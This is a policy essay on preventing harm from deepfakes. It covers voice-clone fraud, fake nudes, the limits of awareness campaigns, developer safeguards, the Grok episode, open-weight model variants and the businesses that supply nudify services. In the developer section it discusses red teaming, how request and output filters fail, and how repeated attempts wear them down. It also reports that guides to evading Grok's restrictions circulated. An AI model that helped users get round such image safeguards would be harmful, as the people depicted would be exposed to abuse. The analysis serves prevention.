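Advice also works better when people get help obtaining the equipment it recommends. The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Occupant Injury*, a set of recommendations on preventing crash injuries, finds too little evidence to judge whether education alone gets parents to use child safety seats, but it recommends combining education with giving out the seats. One community programme that Williams describes combined lessons and publicity with discounts on booster seats, and use doubled from 13 to 26 per cent.

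In 1972 New York's health department began a programme to stop small children falling from apartment windows. Nurses counselled families after a fall, and the department ran advertisements and gave away window guards. The journalist Carolyn Crist reports that 4,200 families received 16,000 free guards, and that falls dropped by about 40 per cent in the following years. In 1976 the city's Board of Health, persuaded by the programme, made landlords install guards. The rule covers any apartment where a child of ten or under lives, according to a history by Toprani, Robinson and colleagues. Reported falls went from 175 in 1977 to 47 in 1980, a drop of nearly three-quarters.

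New York City still tells parents whose windows have no guards to speak to the building's owner. This is much easier to follow than "watch your toddler every minute", because a parent has to act only once and the owner then has a legal duty to do the rest.

### Where the protection leaks away

Advice protects people only if it reaches them, they understand it and see that it applies, they remember it at the right moment, and they then act on it. The table shows what might happen to 1,000 fathers who each receive a call in a daughter's cloned voice. The percentages are invented and fairly generous.

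| Step | Share who get through it | Fathers still on course to be protected |
|---|---|---|
| Has heard the advice to ring back | 70% | 700 |
| Understands that it covers a voice he knows well | 80% | 560 |
| Remembers it while the caller is crying | 50% | 280 |
| Hangs up and rings back | 75% | 210 |

None of the steps looks hopeless, yet about four fathers in five end up unprotected. A publicity campaign that reached every father would raise the number protected only to 300. Raising all four steps to 90 per cent would protect 656, but no public campaign described above came close to that. The multiplication applies each percentage to the fathers who got through the previous step, so the later percentages should describe people who have heard the advice, and they may well be better than average at remembering it.

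The risk of a lapse grows with each call, and the caller needs only one. Suppose a very careful father does the right thing nine times out of ten. If he gets ten such calls over the years, and his lapses are independent of one another, he has a 35 per cent chance of getting through all of them. Safety belts also depend on people doing the right thing every time, which is why Williams calls a programme with only a one-time effect essentially worthless.

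Experience also tends to discourage precautions. Nearly every trip without a seat belt ends safely, and nearly every call that a father takes at face value does him no harm, which reinforces his habit of not checking.

People who see a safety message also often agree with it but assume it is meant for somebody else, which psychologists call the third-person effect. In one American survey that Williams cites, 20 per cent of drivers rated their skills far above average, 52 per cent above average and 28 per cent average. In another, only 6 per cent said that if they were in a crash it would be their own fault. A man who is sure he would recognise his daughter's voice has no reason to think that a warning about cloned voices applies to him.

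The law raised belt use because police could see whether people were wearing belts. A government can't make the father ring back in the same way, because nobody else is present when he decides. It could forbid a woman to post her own portrait, but no one would seriously propose that. Most potential victims of synthetic media therefore get advice with no law behind it, and on the roads advice worked worst in that form.

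Workplaces are an exception because an employer can do more than warn its staff. *Socioeconomic Threats of Deepfakes and the Role of Cyber-Wellness Education in Defense* recounts a Hong Kong case in which criminals used a video call to convince an employee that the chief executive wanted a transfer, and took 25.6 million dollars. An employer can refuse to release any large payment until a second person has confirmed it through another channel, and check that they did.

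### Recognising a fake

Some advice about synthetic media asks people to look and listen for signs that an item is artificial. *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, a guide for journalists and policymakers from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), describes an experiment in which viewers watched five videos, one of them a deepfake, after a warning that they would encounter one. Nearly 80 per cent failed to identify it. Someone picking at random would fail 80 per cent of the time, so the viewers did about as well as guessing. In other work that CNTI cites, up to half of a nationally representative sample could not tell manipulated videos from authentic ones.

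People today probably do worse than the viewers in those experiments, because the studies date from 2024 or earlier and generators have improved a great deal since. At that time, according to CNTI, the most convincing deepfakes still needed a lot of training data and time. *Socioeconomic Threats* already describes cloning a voice from a short recording, often taken from a relative's social media profile, with a result almost impossible to tell from the real voice.

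Training may help somewhat. CNTI reports that people can learn to detect deepfakes better, and that it helps to draw their attention to accuracy and to how cheaply anyone can now make a fake. But a fraud may arrive two years after the lesson, and there is reason to doubt that the improvement lasts that long. Someone who learns to spot odd shadows or a flat tone of voice has learned the faults of that year's generators, and later versions may not have them.

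Even a good ear would not solve the father's problem, because almost all of the calls he gets are genuine. Suppose he receives 1,000 calls in his daughter's voice over several years, one of them a clone, and can tell real from fake 80 per cent of the time, which is far better than the viewers managed. He would have an 80 per cent chance of catching the clone, but he would also suspect about 200 genuine calls. On average, that is about 250 false alarms for every clone he catches, and he would soon stop trusting his suspicions.

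CNTI reports that general warnings about false information similarly lead viewers to discount true news reports as well as false ones. Platforms can partly avoid this by labeling particular items, but labels create problems of their own.

It is better to advise the father to ring back whenever a caller asks for money in a hurry, however genuine the voice sounds. He then doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real, so the precaution works equally well against next year's generators. Such requests are rare, so it takes him little effort. The advice still has to get through all four steps in the table. If it fails at any of them, a bank that holds an unusual payment for a day gives him a second chance.

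The woman in the portrait gains nothing from any of this, since a picture that everyone knows to be fake still hurts her.

### "Post fewer photos"

The standard precaution against fake nudes is to keep photographs of oneself off the internet. But a nudify service needs only one ordinary picture, so a woman who deletes 199 of 200 photographs is as exposed as before. She would have to remove every one, but other people hold some of them, and a colleague or classmate can take a new one with a phone from across the room.

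Locking an account does more against a stranger who collects whatever is public. It may be sensible for a woman who is already being harassed, and it burdens her less than the harassment does. But a stranger who is looking for any victim will probably move on to another profile, leaving the number of victims the same.

The burden of following the advice falls mostly on women and girls. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* (Ringrose, Horeck and Rodda, 2026) cites a report in which 98 per cent of deepfakes were sexual and 99 per cent of those depicted girls or women. Having no pictures online can keep a teenager out of much of her friends' social life, and can mean that an estate agent, a journalist or a candidate for the local council has to give up work that requires a public face. Teachers are also exposed, because they can hardly do their job without being seen by pupils, the people most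 likely to make deepfakes of them. A principal whom Ringrose and colleagues interviewed, given the pseudonym Alan, described pupils putting teachers' faces onto soft pornography.

When advice fails, it also changes how others judge the victim. Once a school has told girls not to post pictures, a girl who did so has broken a rule, and people can start by discussing what she did. The advice suits deepfakes particularly badly because it comes from warnings about sending nudes, where the victim had at least taken or shared an intimate picture. A deepfake victim need not have done either. The students in the study confused the two. One recalled a well-known British criminal case as starting when the woman shared a nude that someone then altered, although the case involved no deepfake. Some of the teachers did not see that a school should treat a fake nude the same as a real one shared without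 consent.

Ringrose and colleagues also cite Canadian research on pupils who had suffered abuse through technology before nudify apps spread. These pupils felt under constant threat at school, and the fear affected their friendships and their dealings with teachers. Warning every girl in a class that a classmate might do this to her could spread some of that fear to girls whom nobody has yet harmed. No one seems to count this effect when assessing awareness campaigns. Under Runyan's criteria for choosing between measures, it belongs under freedom and equity, to be considered alongside the campaign's financial cost.

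### What education can still do

Advocates of deepfake education have good evidence that the public knows too little. Surveys cited by Ringrose and colleagues found that 61 per cent of children and 45 per cent of parents in England did not know or understand the term "deepfake". In Spain, one young person in five said that someone had used AI to make naked images of them before they were eighteen, and very few of them recognised this as abusive or illegal. *Socioeconomic Threats* argues that governments should strengthen "cyber-wellness" education, meaning lessons in staying safe online. It concedes that current programmes are out of date and focus on students while neglecting ordinary adults. However, much of its own curriculum teaches people to write better prompts so that they don't accidentally spread a generator's mistakes, which is not what the father needs.

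Ringrose and colleagues spoke to six teachers from six schools and four girls from two independent schools, so their study cannot show how common anything is. It is more useful for seeing what happens when people have already had some teaching. The four girls were student advisers to a sexual violence charity that had trained them on gender issues, yet they were still unsure what the technology could do or what the law called it. When the interviewers raised generative AI, the girls talked first about ChatGPT and essay plans. Alan, one of the teachers, said that people overestimate how skilled the young are with such tools, and then described several cases at his own school. He was thinking of a clever pupil with advanced software, but nudify services require no skill.

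Williams identifies one clear success for public information. When American parents learned that a front airbag could hurt a small child, large numbers of them moved their children to the back seat. Few had heard of the danger, the remedy was free and obvious, and it soon became a habit. Public information about deepfakes meets the first of these conditions, at least for now, but it meets the other two only for some harms. "Ring back if anyone asks for money urgently" comes much closer to meeting them than "keep your face off the internet".

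Advice should work best after the harm, though most campaigns give it before. A girl who has found a fake nude of herself has a strong reason to look for help. She can search for advice when she needs it instead of remembering a lesson from two years before, and she may need to act only once. Three of the four steps in the father's table become much easier. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a free service called Take It Down, which helps stop the spread of sexual images of minors, and young people in Britain can use the Report Remove helpline. Ringrose and colleagues cite figures showing that 19 per cent of confirmed reports to Report Remove involved digitally altered images, including those made with AI. Like New York's advice to ask the landlord for a window guard, the advice to use these services works only as well as the people who receive the request respond.

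Teachers need the same knowledge, perhaps more than pupils do, because a frightened pupil may tell a teacher first. If school staff already know that a fake nude is a safeguarding matter, and whom to call, the victim may not have to explain this to them.

Education also has the advantage of restricting nobody, which is partly why governments and companies turn to it so readily. Farid (2025), in *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media*, asks for "reasonable and proportional interventions" that leave room for creative uses of the technology. Education doesn't interfere with artists or with patients who want to preserve their voices. Childlight wants more attention to how products are designed, but it still includes digital literacy and parental responsibility in prevention. It objects that some risks have persisted while awareness, education and safeguarding have all grown.

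### Lessons for other people

Schools often give the same lesson to the girls who might appear in a fake nude and the classmates who might make one, though the two groups need different things from it. Ringrose and colleagues report that some students and teachers wanted earlier teaching about consent and sexual violence. Most of that teaching would protect girls by changing what their classmates do. Girls would not have to give anything up, and a classmate who decides against making a picture does not shift the harm to another victim. Finding out whether this teaching works would require counting offences. Testing whether pupils can define a deepfake would not show this, just as the DeKalb students' good marks on the road test did not show that they would crash less.

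The 1985 National Academies chapter extends the argument to people with power over a product. It notes that many injuries happen because somebody, often a manufacturer who should have expected careless customers, did not act on what was already known. Williams similarly thinks it especially important to educate legislators about which measures work. In New York, the nurses and advertisements taught parents about open windows. They also convinced the Board of Health, which could get window guards installed even for families that had never heard of the campaign.

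## What model developers can prevent

A developer can protect the woman in the portrait even if she has never heard of fake nudes. It can act when it collects training data, when it tests the model, each time somebody sends a request or a photograph, when the model produces a picture, and after people report misuse.

Much of the guidance on these controls concerns child sexual abuse material. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written by the child-protection charity Thorn with several AI companies, covers building, releasing and maintaining a model. *Briefly*, a policy summary from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), reports that eleven developers publicly committed to the Thorn guide's principles. These commitments are voluntary. The guide's ratings of each measure's likely impact are the drafters' own estimates.

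### What the model learns from

An image model learns from captioned pictures and can reproduce some of their content, so a developer that trains on abuse images may end up with a model that makes them. Thorn also warns that models can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. A dataset with both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children may therefore be enough to produce such a model. Thorn asks developers to avoid sources known for abuse material and to scan everything else. It also asks those who release open models to do their best to keep adult sexual content and pictures of children out of the same training data.

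Scanning relies partly on hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers its members a list of more than 2.7 million fingerprints of verified abuse images (Swirsky, 2025, *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety*). Classifiers, programs that estimate what a picture shows, can also find images that are not on the list, but they make mistakes.

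Suppose a billion pictures include 3,000 abuse images, and a classifier catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent picture in a thousand. It removes 2,850 abuse images, misses 150 and throws out about a million innocent pictures. The false alarms do little harm at this stage because the developer still has 999 million pictures. In a finished product, the same error rate would mean refusing many paying customers.

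Filtering training data does less to protect the woman in the portrait. Leaving out all nudity makes the model less useful to figure painters and medical illustrators, and further training can undo the omission. Filtering does almost nothing to protect the father, because voice-cloning products are made to copy a voice from a short recording.

### Testing before release

Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave before somebody hostile does. Thorn recommends that developers do this throughout development, use each failure to improve the next version, and repeat the testing after any update that makes the model more capable in a risky area.

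A tester who gets a model to produce child abuse material may have broken the law. Thorn suggests testing separately whether the model can produce adult sexual content, including of a particular person, and whether it can produce realistic depictions of children. A model that does both well, and is good at combining ideas, can probably produce abuse material too. Researchers still don't fully understand when models combine what they have learned, so this inference could be wrong in either direction. Fake nudes of adults are easier to test for, because staff can use photographs of consenting colleagues.

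Testers try only what occurs to them, and a release gives millions of other people access to the model. The testers' findings also protect nobody until the company acts on them.

### Checking requests, photographs and results

When a model runs on the company's own computers, the company can check each request at three points. The first is the text, where a classifier can block a request for something forbidden. This would probably have stopped the colleague if he had asked plainly. The classifier fails when a request sounds harmless, which can happen even when the user isn't trying to disguise it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites research in which image models sexualised women more often than men, and describes cases where a picture is more harmful than its prompt.

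The second point at which a company can intervene is when the user uploads a photograph. Hash matching can catch known abuse images, which the company can then report. It won't catch the woman's portrait, which isn't a known abuse image, and nothing in the portrait shows whether she agreed to the edit. A company can avoid judging consent by refusing to undress any real person. That rule also blocks an adult who wants a swimsuit picture of herself, but this seems acceptable.

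Finally, a classifier can examine the finished picture before the user gets it. This check does not depend on how the user worded the request, so it catches some of what the first check misses. The developer still has to set a threshold between a beach photograph and a sexual one, and people will find pictures that fall just on the permitted side.

Repeated attempts weaken all three checks. If the checks together let through 2 per cent of forbidden requests, a user who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one picture, assuming the attempts are independent. If the company closes the account after five attempts, the chance is below 10 per cent.

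### Limiting access and correcting misuse

Limits on access matter about as much as the quality of the filter. A developer can withhold a risky feature, offer it only to customers whose identity it has checked, or block accounts after repeated refusals. A persistent offender can open another account, but that takes longer than rewording a request to get past a filter. Identity checks also keep out people with innocent reasons for wanting privacy.

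After release, reports of misuse let the company tighten its filters, retrain the model, close accounts and pass child abuse cases to the authorities. NCMEC received about 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. A little over 7,000 of the 2024 reports came in the first half of the year and roughly 60,000 in the second. NCMEC attributes part of the increase to more AI companies reporting, and to reports that cover typed requests and uploads as well as finished images. These changes probably explain more of the sudden jump than a rise in offending does. Some of the reports may even show that filters are working, since a blocked request can now count as a report.

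Thorn also asks developers to embed machine-readable marks in what their models produce. The marks help people identify a synthetic picture later, but they do not prevent anyone from making one.

### How much safeguards vary

Researchers have tested how consistently products refuse requests for a different kind of picture. *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images* (*Public Health Reports*, 2026) covers ten leading image models and two video models. The prompts asked for material on five themes: sunbeds as safe, vaping as healthy, alcohol as safe in pregnancy, smoking as cool for teenagers, and overweight people as objects of stigma. The researchers wrote ten versions of each prompt and sent every version twice to each image model, for a total of 1,000 requests. Two reviewers judged each result, and a third settled disagreements.

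Reviewers judged 521 of the 1,000 images potentially harmful. Vaping had the highest rate, 128 out of 200, and alcohol in pregnancy the lowest, 85 out of 200. The other three themes averaged 51 per cent. Rates varied far more between models. ChatGPT produced no harmful images, while 98 per cent of Reve's were harmful. Each video model received 50 requests, and the reviewers classed 52 per cent of the results from OpenAI's Sora and 30 per cent of those from Google's Flow as harmful.

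One product refused everything and another almost nothing, probably more because of what the companies chose to block than because of what was technically possible. The test is weak evidence of how products handle requests to undress someone, because a company might regard a picture of a healthy-looking vaper as ordinary advertising and still refuse nudes. It also did not measure how many legitimate requests ChatGPT refused.

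Outside researchers cannot safely run the same experiment for child abuse material, for the legal reason Thorn gives. For sexual images, some of the best public evidence comes from a product that millions of people used before its owner restricted it.

### The Grok episode

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on X, the social network that xAI also owned at the time. In late December 2025 users found that they could reply to someone else's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or a sexual pose. Grok then posted the result publicly in the same conversation. On 31 December Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million in the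 nine days that began with it.

Most of the people in Grok's images had probably not asked to be in them. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of the replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. In a collection of 20,000 Grok images, only 6 per cent showed a recognisable public figure, and about a third of those figures were politicians. Bouchaud saw no sign of a guardrail against political fakes. The other images mostly showed ordinary people, and a fake could appear directly beneath the person's own post.

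Three independent estimates of the number of sexualised images followed. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH classed 12,995 of the sample (65 per cent) as sexualised and scaled that share up to the 4.6 million images Grok had made in the period. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a single-day count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

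| Estimate | Period | What counted | Result | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million | 200,000 |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children, including people in swimwear | 65%, or 3.0 million | 273,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 an hour | 161,000 |

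The three daily figures differ by less than a factor of two, and much of the gap between the first two comes from their different definitions. None of the counts measured consent, so some of the images may show adults who asked for them, and many showed people in bikinis rather than nude. The three million figure for Grok is therefore not a count of nonconsensual nudes. Even a smaller number would be extraordinary, given that one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

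The estimate for children is weaker. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to 23,338. With so few images, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in guessing ages add to the uncertainty. Bouchaud's collection contained 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal clothing, which would scale up to about 7,000. Those images mostly date from before the surge, and the categories differ, so the two results do not contradict each other. Either total would be very large for one product in less than a fortnight.

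### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying users (The Independent gives the date as 9 January). The number of images fell significantly. On 14 January X added technical restrictions on undressing people, and said nobody would be able to get pictures of real people in revealing clothes from the account. By 22 January Grok was not responding to most requests to show people in bikinis, though it still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

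The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. The published counts used public posts, so they would have missed anyone who moved there. The fall on X is therefore good evidence that fewer people saw such pictures in their feeds, but weaker evidence that fewer people made them.

Material already in circulation took longer to remove. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still up on 15 January, and that some deleted pictures remained available through direct links. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and one American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting around the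 restrictions were circulating openly.

X took two weeks after Musk's post to block the most obvious requests, and could presumably have blocked them before launch. Engagement gave the company a reason to wait. X's head of product announced on 6 January, without mentioning the images, that the network had just had its highest engagement ever. But legal risk was also a reason to act sooner. SpaceX, which now owns both xAI and X, has put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros in a filing for its stock-market listing.

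### One company in three roles

In the Grok case a single corporate group was developer, deployer and platform, so it had no other firm to point to.

Common ownership has not settled who is responsible. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child abuse material. At the time, xAI was also defending suits that claimed it was responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).

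Regulators have mostly worked from laws written for particular roles. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a case on 12 January against the company that operates X. On 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* describes a provisional notice as the next step if the evidence supports one. British law treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that some standalone chatbots fall outside the law, provided they cannot produce pornography.

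Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that Canada's privacy commissioner found both companies had broken the law and recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place. xAI agreed to some of the recommendations. The commissioner's office cannot fine companies or order them to comply, and has asked for those powers. Samra, a Canadian lawyer, reads the decision as a warning that developers may have to answer for misuse they could have foreseen. Haddon made the same point about car makers and crashes.

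The European Commission's case was still open in early December 2026. Under EU law, a very large platform must assess the risks of its own service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual reports had considered Grok. One of them rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. She also doubts that new rules, such as the EU ban on nudification tools that began in December 2026, will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

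Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the former xAI on 23 November. The central allegation, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), is that executives removed standard safeguards to win users and then told the public that strong ones existed. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) notes that Oregon also treats offering Grok with inadequate safeguards as unlawful in itself. If a court agreed, a developer could break the law without making any false promise. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

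### When anyone can download the model

All of X's restrictions worked because Grok ran on the company's own computers. With an open-weight model, only the controls applied before release remain, and users can undo some of those.

People can adapt an image model by training it further, which used to need expensive equipment. A newer, much cheaper method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file that is easy to share. Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute found that people had trained add-ons for producing pictures of one particular person on as few as 20 photographs, using a good home computer.

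On one popular hosting site, the Oxford team found 34,439 such variants tagged "celebrity", and users had downloaded them 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. The tag was used loosely, since one person it covered had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the hundred most popular variants, 97 depicted women, mostly actresses and musicians. The team then examined 15,349 variants of two well-known model families on two sites and judged that 2,083 were made to depict an identifiable person, who was a woman in 96 per cent of cases.

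Hawkins and colleagues chose not to generate images, so they cannot say how often people used these variants to make sexual pictures. About 15 per cent of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy" and fewer than 1 per cent "nude", but uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags because the site forbade suggestive pictures of real people. Each download may have produced no pictures or thousands, and the figures exclude privately shared variants. The data are two years old, and either site may have changed its rules since.

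The sites' rules did not stop the trade. One site banned content published without the consent of the people it showed, yet the team found almost 200 deepfake variants there. The other mainly policed the sample pictures on each variant's page, so an uploader could show decent samples and still offer a variant that could make much worse images. That site did enforce its ban on realistic depictions of minors. It had blocked about 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse material, and the researchers found no variant for depicting real-looking children. Offenders usually share such variants in more hidden places. Swirsky mentions one who circulated links to models of 128 victims.

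### How far to restrict open models

NCMEC wants every image-generation service to take measures against child sexual abuse material, and argues that marketing a generator without them amounts to facilitating the crime. Hawkins and colleagues want hosting sites to delete model variants that break their rules, ban the heaviest uploaders and ask for evidence that the person depicted consented. They also suggest that developers filter more sexual content out of training data, though they concede that later training limits the effect.

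The usual objections are that restrictions slow innovation, burden small companies more than large ones and limit free expression. Openness also lets researchers inspect a model directly instead of relying on the developer's description, and lets a small firm adapt one without paying a larger competitor for every picture or sending it customers' data. A law requiring controls that only a company running its own servers could provide would probably favor the few companies that already do. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, part of one such company, during the study, which is relevant to the recommendations but not to the counts. The counts were possible only because the hosting sites are public. Nobody outside a closed service can make a similar list of what its users do.

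Restricting new models may still prevent some harm, although nobody can recall the models that people have already downloaded and a determined offender will keep using them. Uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, when the newer of the two model families came out. In the Oxford sample, variants that targeted a real person made up 29 per cent of the newer family and 7 per cent of the older one. Uploads had already been rising, so the release may not explain the whole jump, but better and more adaptable models appear to attract people who would not have bothered with the old ones.

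The case for restriction is strongest for variants that depict one person. Researchers and small firms would still have the general model, and an actor who wants a variant of himself can consent to it. Restriction would also be fairly easy to start. About half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted a single variant, so the other half had posted roughly 96 per cent of the total, including 975 from one user. Some uploaders would move to private channels, but casual users are less likely to follow them there.

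Harm from general models is harder to prevent. A developer can test a model, clean its training data and decline to release it if it performs badly, but cannot guarantee what others will later train it to do. A law that demanded such a guarantee would in effect ban open image models. The offence that the British government announced in early 2025 is much narrower. It covers possessing, creating or distributing a model optimised to produce child sexual abuse material.

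## Nudify services and the companies that supply them

The colleague who copied the woman's portrait sent it to a nudify service instead of downloading a model. The service had already done the technical work and returned a fake nude within minutes. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, but a nudify service is a business that needs other companies to host its site, process its payments and help new customers find it. Each of these companies could refuse to deal with it.

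### How the business works

Nudify services give new users a few free pictures, then charge for more. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) covers 181 websites that make sexual images from photographs of real people, and puts the usual price at 10 to 50 US cents a picture or 10 to 20 dollars a month. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that deals with online abuse, describes the same arrangement on ten leading sites. Of the 163 sites that people in Britain could reach in April 2026, two checked visitors' ages, 61 only had a button for visitors to confirm they were over 18, and 100 had neither.

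A nudify service can run a downloaded model on rented computers or pay for access to someone else's model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue reports that most services start from open, general-purpose image models. Operators don't say which models they use, so outsiders can seldom trace a fake nude back to the model's developer.

Customers do much of the marketing. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) examined 78,308 posts and comments from six adult AI communities on Reddit and found 3,683 that mentioned a commercial nudify app. Two-thirds of those included a referral link, which typically earns the sender free credits when somebody else buys. Only one of the 3,683 mentioned consent. The ten most active promoters each posted links on fewer than 15 of the 165 days studied, so banning the busiest accounts would have made little difference. Larger services also pay commission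 in money. One claims to have paid promoters 2.6 million dollars at up to 40 per cent of revenue, which would mean they brought in at least 6.5 million dollars in sales.

There are fewer nudify businesses than websites, and an operator with several sites loses little when one closes. *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Bellingcat, 2024) traced several brands to shared dedicated servers, a sign of a single operator, and found payments passing through redirect sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue compared site icons, servers and contact addresses and identified at least 12 groups of sites, each with a common operator.

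Estimates of the size of the trade depend heavily on what researchers count. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025), from the investigative news site Indicator, reports just over 10 million visits to ten leading services in October 2025. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimates 161 million visits to its top ten in the three months to February 2026, or about 54 million a month. Growth is unlikely to explain this fivefold gap. The institute also included face-swappers, video generators, photo editors and clothes-changing tools that lacked safeguards, and many of their visitors may have wanted something innocent. Both figures are modelled web traffic, and neither measures how many pictures people made.

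### Two maps of the supply chain

The safeguards that work for a large AI company suit these services badly. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025), a short workshop paper from Brown University, compares the tools used to make fake nudes of adults with the remedies in a 2024 report by NIST, the US standards agency. The tools were open-source face-swapping models and roughly 200 programs that let people without technical skill make such images.

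Ding and Suresh found three mismatches between the NIST remedies and nudify services. Labels and watermarks do not help a woman when viewers already know the picture is fake. Lists of known abuse images work for children, because every sexual image of a child is illegal, but no comparable list shows which adults consented. Filters on typed requests do nothing when the customer only uploads a photograph. The NIST remedies assume a well-meaning company with some badly behaved users, whereas a nudify operator wants the picture made. Ding and Suresh analyzed documents and did not test any safeguards. Some of their analysis is also dated, since they describe tools whose results often looked fake. But their point about the operator's motives still holds, and it is a good reason to look at the operator's suppliers.

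The same two researchers and a colleague drew a fuller map in February 2026. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, combined more than a hundred sources, including journalism, academic studies, company rules and laws. They included a technology only if several concrete sources documented its part in the abuse, and ended up with 11 kinds in five roles:

- Creation: training datasets, models, and the apps or sites that put a model in front of a customer.
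- Distribution: the sites and networks where people post the results.
- Discovery: forums for people who make deepfakes, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- Infrastructure: sites that host code and models, and providers of cloud, domain and sign-in services.
- Money: payment processors.

The map is useful for finding gaps. When Ding and colleagues compared it with 63 American state laws on intimate deepfakes, only five explicitly covered any technology company. But the map has no quantities, so a planner can't use it to determine which link matters most. Ding and colleagues leave the effects of cutting a link to future research.

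### What each supplier can withdraw

The table sets out the main suppliers to a service that already has a model.

| Supplier | What it can withdraw | How quickly | What the service can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and content-delivery companies | The site's connection to its visitors | At once, if the site has no spare | Move to another host, often under a new address |
| Sign-in providers | Logging in with an existing account | At once | Ask for an email address instead |
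| Payment companies | Card payments | At once for a known seller, slower if an intermediary hides it | Take cryptocurrency, or cards through an intermediary |
| App stores | The listing and in-app sales | Months, in the best-documented case | Describe the app as something else, or rely on its website |
| Search engines | A place in the results | No measured case | Rely on returning customers and referral links |
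| Advertising platforms | Advertisements and the accounts that placed them | Some advertisements ran for months | Open new accounts |
| Messaging apps | Bots that make the pictures inside the app | Often only after journalists complain | Start a replacement bot |

Researchers have seen services make most of these moves, though the switch to email sign-in is an assumption. The withdrawal is quick, and most of the delay comes earlier, while the supplier notices the service and decides to act.

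Hosting is the most concentrated part of the chain. In July 2025, Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, published with Indicator, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 sites, and that Google supplied sign-in for 53. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 104 of the 181 sites it examined used Cloudflare. The samples differ, but the second count should have been much lower if the large hosts had withdrawn after the first. The institute says there is nothing to suggest that these suppliers know what they are supporting, but ignorance becomes a weaker excuse each time someone publishes such a count.

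Payment companies have a harder job because services disguise the sale. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue followed the payment process on 28 sites and found card pages that looked ordinary but converted the money into cryptocurrency. Some services accept a messaging app's own currency, which customers buy through Apple or Google, so two companies that ban nudify apps indirectly handle payments for nudify bots. Operators probably lose sales when they lose card payments, since they would hardly take so much trouble over cards if their customers were happy to pay in cryptocurrency, but nobody has measured how many.

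A company's own choices are easiest to see in search. In the same study, simple searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo returned links to nudify apps on the first page, often through articles ranking the "best" ones. Six chatbots, including Google's and Microsoft's, refused to list any. Search results are harder to clean up, since a link may lead to an article on an unrelated website, but Google and Microsoft have already decided that they shouldn't answer such requests.

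### What happened after withdrawals

The most complete withdrawal hit the largest deepfake pornography site, which also had a forum where people commissioned videos. The site closed in early May 2025. NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) quotes its notice, which said that a "critical service provider" had ended service permanently and that lost data made it impossible to continue. Nobody has publicly identified the provider or confirmed a connection to the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish such images and had passed the US House of Representatives a week earlier. Losing the data probably mattered as much as losing the provider, since a site with a good backup could have moved to another provider.

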